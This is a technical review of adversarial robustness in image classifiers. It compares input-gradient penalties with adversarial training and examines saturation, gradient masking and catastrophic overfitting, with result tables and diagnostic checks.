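This update is a weighted mix of the weight gradients from the clean and perturbed images, like DataGrad's, except that c is larger for images with larger input gradients. With λ = h = 0.1, an image with D = 0.5 has c = 1, so the program trains on the perturbed image alone. An image with D = 1 has c = 2, so the program doubles the perturbed image's weight gradient and subtracts the clean image's.

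For L-infinity attacks, they replace u with the gradient's signs divided by √d, which makes the direction's L2 length 1. The finite difference then estimates ‖g‖₁/√d, so the squared penalty is 3,072 times smaller than λ‖g‖₁² on CIFAR-10. Values of λ can be compared between methods only if both scale the norm the same way.

### A direct test at a very small budget

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used one architecture throughout their CIFAR-10 comparison of the penalty with adversarial training: six convolutional layers with 64 output channels, batch normalisation and ReLU units, followed by one linear layer. They varied the strength of each of these methods:

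- an L1 or L2 penalty on the input gradient
- an equal mix of clean images and one-step attacks, under an L-infinity or L2 budget
- PGD attacks with seven steps from a random starting point
- the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which acts on differences between the gradients of the class scores instead of the gradient of the loss

They then attacked every network with PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.5% of its range. They measured each network's clean accuracy, the average size of its input gradient, and the share of images whose predicted class the attack changed.

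With penalty weights of ε/2, as given by Proposition 3, the L1 penalty closely matched training on L-infinity attacks at every strength, and the L2 penalty closely matched training on L2 attacks. With the budgets rescaled by d^(1/p), the curves for the two norms also nearly coincided. PGD training gave similar results to one-step training, even though PGD recomputes the gradient at each step.

Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, whichever method had produced them. The gradient penalties and all the forms of adversarial training gave equivalent trade-offs between clean accuracy and vulnerability. The only exception was the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which had a much worse trade-off at high strengths. It acts on every pair of classes, including pairs that barely affect the loss, which may explain why it reduced accuracy more.

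#### Why L1 and L2 penalties behaved alike

L1 and L2 penalties can favour very different gradients, as the earlier comparison of spread and concentrated gradients showed. In these networks, however, the average L1 norm was almost exactly proportional to the average L2 norm, with the same ratio for every training method, so lowering one also lowered the other.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain this by assuming that the gradient's entries behave like uncorrelated random values with mean zero and equal variance. If the entries are also normally distributed, the L1 norm is 44 times the L2 norm, the ratio given earlier. The rescaled L2 budget is 55 times the L-infinity budget, so the L2 penalty would be about 25% stronger than the L1 penalty. This difference is small enough for the two curves to nearly overlap on a plot covering a wide range of strengths.

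#### How much the test establishes

The attack budget of 0.5% is about 1.3 brightness levels out of 255, while most work on CIFAR-10 uses 8. If the loss were smooth, raising the budget to 8 levels would multiply the first-order penalty by about 6 and the leading part of the remainder by about 39. Two networks with the same gradients at the clean images could therefore be equally robust in this test but differ in robustness at the usual budget.

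When training stops can also affect such a comparison. In a related experiment with PGD training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the test error fell throughout training, while the cross-entropy on test images rose from about the fortieth epoch. Vulnerability followed the cross-entropy, so stopping early was itself a defence.

### Finlay and Oberman's results at larger budgets

Finlay and Oberman compared the methods at 2 and 8 brightness levels, using a ResNeXt-34 network with ReLU units. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with PGD and three other methods, including one that uses no gradients, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The exact penalty below uses double backpropagation. "Free" adversarial training saves time by using one backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights.

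| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Exact squared L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 87.4% | 66.1% | 19.6% | 9.9 |
| Finite-difference penalty, λ = 0.1, h = 0.01 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Finite-difference penalty, λ = 1, h = 0.1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| 7-step adversarial training, ε = 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
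| 7-step adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |
| Free adversarial training, lighter setting | 93.2% | 77.4% | 36.1% | 1.9 |

At 2/255, the best penalised network is 1.7 points behind the best adversarially trained one, a gap about as large as chance could produce with 1,000 images. Finlay and Oberman put adversarial training's advantage at about 5 points. At 8/255, the lead of the network adversarially trained at 2/255 is consistent with that figure, but the one trained at 8/255 leads the penalised network by 12.7 points. Its clean accuracy is 7.3 points lower than the penalised network's.

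Training with the finite-difference penalty took about half as long as seven-step adversarial training. Free adversarial training was faster still, and it gave more robustness than the penalty with λ = 0.1 at nearly the same clean accuracy. Training with the exact penalty took almost as long as seven-step training and gave much less robustness than the finite-difference version.

#### The effect of the step

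Finlay and Oberman repeated the L1 experiment with λ = 1 and different steps. The second column assumes pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Step h | Change per pixel, in brightness levels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 60.3% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 74.2% | 61.2% | 21.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 85.5% | 73.5% | 30.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |
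| 1 | 4.6 | 94.5% | 54.1% | 16.1% |

Lengthening the step h from 0.0001 to 0.1 raised both clean and robust accuracy, even though shorter steps estimate the gradient norm more accurately. Finlay and Oberman's explanation is that the finite difference over a longer step also reflects how far the loss departs from a straight line, so minimising it reduces part of the remainder along with the gradient. The benefit disappeared at h = 1. For the same estimated norm, c is a tenth as large there as at h = 0.1, so the perturbed images have less influence on the weights.

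#### Gradient, remainder and margin

Finlay and Oberman also derive a condition under which no attack within the budget can succeed. Let s(x) be the highest probability the model gives to a wrong class minus the probability it gives to the correct one. When the prediction is right, −s(x) is the lead of the correct class. Let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which s can exceed its linear approximation, over all images and all perturbations of size at most ε. The prediction cannot change within the budget if

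−s(x) ≥ ε‖∇s(x)‖_dual + ω(ε).

This is the first-order formula for s with an upper limit on the remainder. The next table gives estimates for CIFAR-10 and L2 perturbations of length 0.5. The last column shows the lead an image with an average gradient would need.

| Training | Average gradient norm | ω(0.5) | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 1.80 | 3.33 |
| Exact squared L2 penalty, λ = 1 | 2.75 | 1.31 | 2.69 |
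| Finite-difference L2 penalty, λ = 1 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 7-step adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The lead can't exceed 1, so the condition never holds for the ordinary network or the network trained with the exact penalty. The finite-difference penalty reduced both the gradient and the remainder to about the same level as adversarial training.

The average L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example found by attacks was 0.12 for the ordinary network, 0.15 with the exact penalty, 0.81 with the finite-difference penalty and 0.74 after adversarial training. This comparison favours the penalty because it measures L2 distance, while the adversarial training used L-infinity attacks.

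The condition would guarantee robustness if ω were known, but Finlay and Oberman had to estimate it from samples. For their best L1-penalised network, the estimate implied that at least 44.7% of images were safe at 8/255, but the network classified only 41.3% correctly under attack.

They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the squared L2 penalty. At λ = 1, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 89.7% of clean images, 47.2% of images attacked at 2/255 and 4.1% at 8/255. Training took 34 hours on four graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. They did not have the resources to run standard multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet, so the experiment shows that the penalty scales to large datasets but not how well it works compared with adversarial training.

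### ImageNet with a smooth network

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made the missing comparison with Swin-B, a vision transformer whose activation functions are smooth. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it for another 100 epochs with double backpropagation on the loss

0.8 L(x) + 1.2 ε‖g‖₁, with ε = 4/255.

Dividing by 0.8 gives L(x) + 1.5ε‖g‖₁, which is the first-order formula for a budget of 6/255. The penalty was therefore stronger than the formula prescribes for the tested budget. The attack was AutoAttack with L-infinity budgets.

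| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 1/255 | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| L1 gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| 3-step adversarial training, ε = 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty's robust accuracy is 0.4, 1.2 and 4.5 points below that of adversarial training at the three budgets, but it takes 37% less time per batch and keeps slightly more clean accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that adversarial training at a smaller budget might have widened the gaps at 1/255 and 2/255. Changing the two weights to 0.6 and 1.4 raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

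A small gradient at the clean image could hide a vulnerability from attacks that follow gradients, but several checks suggest that this isn't happening here. AutoAttack includes a search that uses no gradients, and doubling the iterations of its other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points. The penalised network's accuracy was 63.6% against perturbations made with the adversarially trained network's gradients, compared with 54% against those made with its own.

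#### Smooth activation functions

Earlier studies had found the gradient penalty much less effective than adversarial training, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that ReLU units were the cause. They took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GeLU or SiLU units, which have a similar curve but no kink. The replacement reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained every version, including the original, for three epochs. They then trained copies for 50 epochs with either adversarial training or the gradient penalty, which had the same weight as the loss. They measured robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 4/255.

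| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised the penalty's robust accuracy by 23 points but adversarial training's by only 1.

A single unit max(0, wx + b) illustrates the problem. Its derivative with respect to x is w when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Lowering b can switch the unit off and remove its contribution to the gradient penalty, but the penalty's derivative with respect to b is zero on both sides of the switch, so double backpropagation through the penalty contributes nothing to the update of b. With a smooth unit, the derivative with respect to x changes gradually as b changes, so the penalty can contribute to the update.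 Adversarial training avoids the difficulty because it differentiates the loss at a perturbed image, and the loss of a ReLU network is continuous even where its gradient jumps.

This could also explain Finlay and Oberman's results with ReLU networks. Double backpropagation misses the effect of units switching on or off. A finite difference with step length h includes this effect when the step crosses a kink, but each crossing changes the weight gradient by an amount proportional to 1/h. Short steps therefore make the updates noisy, because they cross few kinks and each crossing has a very large effect. A step of 0.1 may be long enough to average over many crossings.

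Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks, which have no kinks, failed to train at the required penalty strength when the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser was non-adaptive (it didn't adjust its step for each weight). They suggest that the drastic change in the gradient norm at the start of training also contributed to earlier failures.

### Robust training without input gradients

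*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* does without derivatives with respect to the pixels. Its linear approximation relies on the fact that, for a particular input z, a whole layer of ReLUs acts like a simple matrix:

ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ) z,

where I is the identity matrix and v is the unit vector that points along the negative part of z. For z = (3, −4), v = (0, −1), and the matrix removes the second coordinate to give (3, 0).

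At each layer, the program computes the change that the ReLUs make, ReLU(z) − z. It passes this change through the remaining layers without their ReLUs to get a direction in the space of class scores. It then multiplies that direction by a random number between −1 and 1 and adds the result to the scores. The penalty is the cross-entropy between the network's original prediction and its prediction from the changed scores. Unlike the dual-norm penalty, it doesn't depend on the correct label.

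Seven matching directions in the 784-dimensional pixel space account for much of the network's vulnerability on MNIST. AutoAttack changed 28.0% of the ordinary network's predictions at a relative L2 budget of 0.1, which limits the perturbation's L2 norm to 10% of the image's. Removing the seven directions from the perturbations reduced this to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.4%.

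The next table compares the method with adversarial training under AutoAttack. All three defended networks were trained for a target relative L2 budget of 0.075.

| Attack budget | Ordinary | Householder method | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative L2, 0.012 | 99.10% | 99.20% | 99.17% | 99.16% |
| Relative L2, 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| Relative L2, 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
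| Relative L2, 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 25.00% | 70.05% | 86.47% | 88.67% |

The Householder method matches 40-step PGD training up to a budget of 0.012 and three-step training up to 0.02. But at those budgets the ordinary network is within 0.4 points of all three methods, so there is little robustness to gain, and the agreement is weak evidence that the methods work equally well. At 0.075 the Householder method provides most of the benefit of adversarial training, but at 0.15 it trails 40-step training by almost 16 points. It probably falls behind because each layer's reflection is exact only at the clean image, and larger perturbations change which units are on.

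### The budgets at which the two agree

On ImageNet, the penalty and adversarial training give results within about a point of each other for perturbations up to 2/255. The two methods also give similar results on Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks at about 1.3/255. At 4/255, the gap is 3 to 5 points for networks with smooth activations and 25 points for the ReLU network trained with double backpropagation.

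The evidence at 8/255 is less consistent. Finlay and Oberman's best penalised network trails adversarial training by 12.7 points, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a gap of only 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, a smaller residual network. Their penalised network reached 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.7% on clean images, against 42.1% and 69.8% for adversarial training. That 69.8% suggests a weak baseline, since Finlay and Oberman's adversarially trained network reached 83.7% on clean images, though with a different architecture.

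The two Swin-B networks show why the gap grows with the budget. At clean images they have almost the same average L2 gradient norm (0.31 for both) and similar curvature, measured by the largest second derivative in any direction (0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training). The penalty controls the gradient at the clean image, but the penalised network's gradient grows faster along the path to an attacked image. Its loss is lower than the adversarially trained network's very close to the clean image but higher further away, because adversarial training lowers the loss near the end of that path.

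Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also applied the penalty at attacked images, starting from the adversarially trained network. After one epoch, the network's accuracy at 4/255 rose from 56.12% to 56.49%. Applying the penalty at images with Gaussian noise instead raised the penalised network's accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04% after ten epochs.

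## When does the formula mislead a training run?

Training can make the formula's value small while the robust loss stays large. One cause is saturation, in which a model becomes so confident on clean inputs that its loss is almost flat around them. The other is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network in one-step adversarial training suddenly stops resisting multi-step attacks but still resists one-step attacks.

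### Saturation

In the earlier logistic regression example, where m = 2 and ‖w‖₁ = 10, multiplying the weights and bias by 5 raises the margin to 10 and the L1 norm to 50. The model is no more robust, because an adversary still needs a budget of ε = 0.2 to bring the margin to zero. But the probability of the wrong class on the clean input falls from 0.119 to 0.000045, and the input gradient shrinks with it. The table compares several scaling factors at ε = 0.3.

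| Weights and bias multiplied by | L1 norm of the input gradient | Formula | True robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.48 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.0023 | 0.0007 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.0000002 | 0.00000006 | 10.0 |

Training with the gradient penalty can lead to such a model. Once the margin is above about 1.28, scaling up the weights and bias lowers both the clean loss and the penalty. If every training example has a margin this large, the penalised loss keeps falling however far the weights and bias are scaled up. In this example, the exact robust loss at ε = 0.3 rises with the scaling factor, so minimising it would favour smaller weights.

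The earlier bound on the remainder, ε²‖w‖₁²/8, grows from 1.1 to 28 when the factor goes from 1 to 5. The loss curves mostly near the decision boundary, so measuring the curvature at the clean input would not reveal the problem. The second-order term at that input adds only 0.005 to the formula.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when small or uninformative gradients keep gradient-based attacks from finding adversarial examples. Saturation doesn't always cause it. With a factor of 5, the gradient's signs are unchanged, so FGSM still finds the worst perturbation. With a factor of 10, the correct class's probability can round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. A gradient computed from this probability is then zero, so the attack leaves the input unchanged.

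Ma, Faghri and colleagues (*SOAR*, 2020) observed masking in a ResNet-10 trained on CIFAR-10. Their penalty combined the input gradient with second derivatives, and they tried evaluating it at three different points. They then attacked each network with PGD at 8/255, using gradients from either that network or a separate, ordinary one.

| Where training evaluated the penalty | Clean accuracy | Attack with own gradients | Attack with the other network's gradients |
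|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 91.73% | 89.24% | 2.86% |
| Image with random noise | 91.70% | 90.82% | 9.16% |
| Image after a one-step attack | 87.95% | 56.06% | 79.25% |

A network's own gradients should normally produce the stronger attack. The order is reversed in the first two rows, so these networks have many adversarial examples that attacks using their own gradients miss. The first network was also extremely confident, with its highest class probability averaging 99.99% on the test images, compared with 70.33% for a network trained on PGD attacks.

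This is not evidence that the first-order penalty alone causes masking. When Ma and colleagues trained with that penalty at clean images, accuracy was 23.65% under the attack using the network's own gradients and 68.58% under the transferred attack, which is the order expected without masking. The logistic example shows that the first-order penalty allows saturation, but not how often saturation happens in deep networks.

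Evaluating the second-order penalty at attacked images probably did not remove all the masking. A targeted attack using the DLR loss reduced the accuracy of the network trained this way to 18.25%, compared with 38.99% for the PGD-trained network.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter identified catastrophic overfitting in 2020 while studying one-step training as a lower-compute alternative to PGD training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked it almost batch by batch in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Images with small margins tended to lose their robustness first.

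*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the end state at a larger budget, ε = 16/255. Its ResNet-18 was also trained on CIFAR-10, with one-step attacks from random starting points.

| Checkpoint | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under 10-step PGD | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% | 17.85% |
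| End of training | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0% | 0% |

On CIFAR-100, the same method finished with 47.41% accuracy under FGSM and 39.40% on clean images, so the attack was making images easier to classify.

### Attacks that lower the loss

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links the collapse to abnormal adversarial examples. These are perturbed images with a lower loss than the clean image, even though the attack follows the gradient to increase the loss. This can happen when the loss rises near the clean image and falls again before the end of the step.

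For example, suppose that moving t brightness levels in the FGSM direction gives a loss of

L(t) = 0.2 + 0.3t − 0.04t².

With a budget of 8 levels, the formula predicts a loss of 0.2 + 0.3 × 8 = 2.6. The FGSM image has a loss of 0.04, below the clean loss of 0.2. Between 3 and 4 levels, however, the loss reaches 0.76, high enough for a two-class model to misclassify the image. PGD with steps of 2 levels reaches this loss after two steps.

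The exact formula gives too high a value here, but one-step training instead uses the finite-difference estimate of the gradient norm. That estimate is (0.04 − 0.2)/8 = −0.02 per level, although a norm can't be negative. The training objective is therefore small even though the robust loss is large.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a collapsed network trained at a fixed budget such as 8 levels. Its FGSM accuracy dropped sharply at 2 levels but was high at 6. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network resists particular step lengths instead of the whole range. They and Lin both argue that training on abnormal examples distorts the decision boundary further and so produces more of them.

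### Measuring the loss of linearity

In 2019, Qin and co-authors proposed the local linearity error, the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max | L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ |, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

γ bounds the absolute value of the first-order formula's remainder. Qin and co-authors trained networks to keep both γ and the linear change g·δ small, where δ is the perturbation that attains γ. They reported 54.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255, but Ma and colleagues say that neither they nor another group could reproduce the results. Finding γ requires a search over perturbations, and an incomplete search underestimates it.

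Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced gradient alignment in 2020. It compares the directions of the input gradients at the clean image and at a random point in the L-infinity box:

average of cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ), with η drawn uniformly from the box.

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. GradAlign adds a penalty that keeps the average cosine high during one-step training.

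Gradient alignment cannot detect saturation in logistic regression. The gradient at every input is a positive multiple of the same vector, so the cosine is always 1, even for an example where the formula gives 0.0007 and the robust loss is 5.0. The local linearity error for that example is 5.0.

Teymourian and colleagues propose PertAlign, a measure that takes less compute. It is the cosine between the gradient used to create the attack and the gradient at the attacked image. One-step training already computes the first gradient, and extending the usual backward pass to the pixels gives the second. For short steps, they show that 1 − PertAlign depends only on the part of the gradient's change that is perpendicular to the gradient. If the gradient grows without changing direction, PertAlign therefore stays at 1, so it also fails to detect saturation.

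In one FGSM run, PertAlign and gradient alignment both began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. PertAlign took less computation than gradient alignment but gave no earlier warning in that run, although Teymourian and colleagues describe it as the earliest warning. Pan found a longer warning using the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, which fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. Statistical warning signs computed from once-per-epoch measurements were much less useful, appearing in only 3 of 11 collapsing runs.

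### Competing explanations

The recent explanations agree that one-step attacks stop being informative, but they disagree about why.

Teymourian and colleagues attribute the collapse to attacks of fixed size and limited variety. Zhao and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular prediction. They argue that FGSM perturbations contain a weak pattern for each class, and that the network learns to predict the label from it. When they added a training term that pushed perturbations away from their class average, the CIFAR-10 network finished with 33.99% accuracy under ten-step PGD instead of 0%. However, perturbations within a class were less similar under FGSM training than under PGD training, which would be surprising if a common pattern dominated them.

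Lin attributes the collapse to shortcuts that let the network resist the training attack without becoming robust. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) instead reports that the network almost completely forgets features shared by several classes. The forgetting and the collapse occur together, but that doesn't establish which causes the other.

Pan argues that the weights drift in directions that hardly affect the training loss. As evidence, Pan uses a running average of the weights that stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD. Minimizing the training loss therefore did little to reverse the drift.

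The clearest disagreement is about where in the network the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues found unusually large weights in collapsed networks and suspect that these carry the backdoor. Pan restored the 20% of weight tensors that accounted for most of the change, but accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, which suggests that the damage is widespread. The two experiments used different budgets and methods of selecting weights, so neither refutes the other.

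Changing the attack, penalising large weights and resetting the weights can each prevent the collapse, so the success of one remedy doesn't prove that the corresponding explanation is right.

### Remedies and their results

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the step length. In the quadratic example, the slope is 0.3 at the clean image and −0.34 after 8 levels. Dividing the second slope by the first gives v = −1.13, which puts the peak at 8/(1 − v) = 3.75 levels. SORA uses the same expression, but with a fixed numerator of about 5 levels and a running average of v over earlier batches. It caps the result at twice the budget, then draws a random step between zero and that length for each pixel value.

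Zhao and colleagues penalise weights that lie far from their layer's average magnitude. Pan resets the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. PathMNIST contains tissue images, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Remedy | Data and budget | With the remedy | Comparison |
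|---|---|---|---|
| SORA | PathMNIST, 8/255 | 35.54% | 0.42% (FGSM training) |
| SORA | ImageNet-100, 8/255 | 18.56% | 0% (FGSM training) |
| Penalty on outlying weights | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 15.70% | 0% (FGSM with random starts) |
| Reset to average weights | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.45% | 29.1% (same training, no resets) |

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the norm of the training attack. This method reaches 49.62% on CIFAR-10 with a noisy start and a term that encourages consistent predictions. The basic version takes 2% more computation than FGSM training.

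Results for the same remedy vary widely between settings. GradAlign reached 47.99% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the benchmark that Pan uses, but it collapsed in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs at 16/255. N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise before the gradient step, scored 47.77% on CIFAR-10 but 1.90% on PathMNIST.

Of SORA's two components, the adaptive step length mattered much more than the random sampling on PathMNIST. Removing the adaptive step length reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random sampling reduced it only to 45.35%. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the longest permitted step almost throughout training, so the step length was nearly constant.

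Pan's reset works only if the average is still robust. It failed in plain FGSM training, where the average drifted along with the weights and accuracy reached only 38.34%. The reset acted in only one of the four runs behind the main result. None of the four collapsed, but as Pan acknowledges, that is statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

### Checks for a training run

The most direct check is to compare the predicted increase in the loss with the measured one. For a batch of held-out images, compute ε‖g‖_dual at several budgets, from well below the training budget to somewhat above it. Then run a multi-step attack at each budget and calculate

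( loss under attack − clean loss ) / ( ε‖g‖_dual ).

The ratio should approach 1 as ε shrinks. For logistic regression, the exact ratios are as follows.

| Budget ε | Original model | Weights and bias multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 1,500 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 7,400 |

A ratio that rises this steeply indicates saturation. Computing the ratio for individual images also helps, because a few images with large gradients can dominate an average. A ratio below 1 may mean that the loss really flattens out or that the attack is too weak.

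Running FGSM at the same budgets helps detect catastrophic overfitting. In the quadratic example, the FGSM ratio is 0.73 at 2 levels, 0.47 at 4 and −0.07 at 8. A negative ratio means the images are abnormal, and a PGD loss far above the FGSM loss means a single step no longer finds the worst perturbations.

The multi-step attack needs enough steps to reveal the collapse. After the collapse, Pan's network appeared to have 86% accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255, but ten-step PGD defeated it. One of Zhao and colleagues' collapsed networks still had 11.40% accuracy after 10 steps, but 3.74% after 50 and 0.08% under AutoAttack.

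A short PGD test on held-out images after each epoch usually catches a collapse during training. In Pan's healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best value, but in the first abnormal epoch of every observed collapse, it dropped by at least 9.6 points. This test can still fail. One network kept 59.2% accuracy under PGD on the validation images but had 25.6% under 50-step PGD on test images. The final evaluation therefore needs separate test images and a stronger attack.

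Masking can be detected by attacking the model with perturbations made from another network's gradients and with a gradient-free method, such as the Square attack in AutoAttack. If either does more damage than PGD with the model's own gradients, those gradients are masking adversarial examples. An attack on the gap between class scores is also useful because that gap doesn't saturate when the model becomes confident. Several attacks are necessary because a single attack can overstate robustness. The Ma and colleagues network had 68.57% accuracy under SimBA, a gradient-free attack, but 18.25% under the targeted DLR attack.

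Counting the nonzero entries of the input gradient takes little extra computation. The masked CIFAR-10 network averaged 1,043 nonzero entries out of 3,072, while the PGD-trained network had all 3,072. The network trained with the penalty at attacked images had 3,069 but was still weak under the DLR attack, so a normal count doesn't rule out masking.

Finally, accuracy should fall to almost zero when the budget covers the whole pixel range, but this test works only if the step size grows with the budget. Ma and colleagues kept 20 steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 40/255 from its random starting value. The masked network's accuracy was 9.7%, not far from the PGD-trained network's 3.3%, and much of the drop may have come from the random start.
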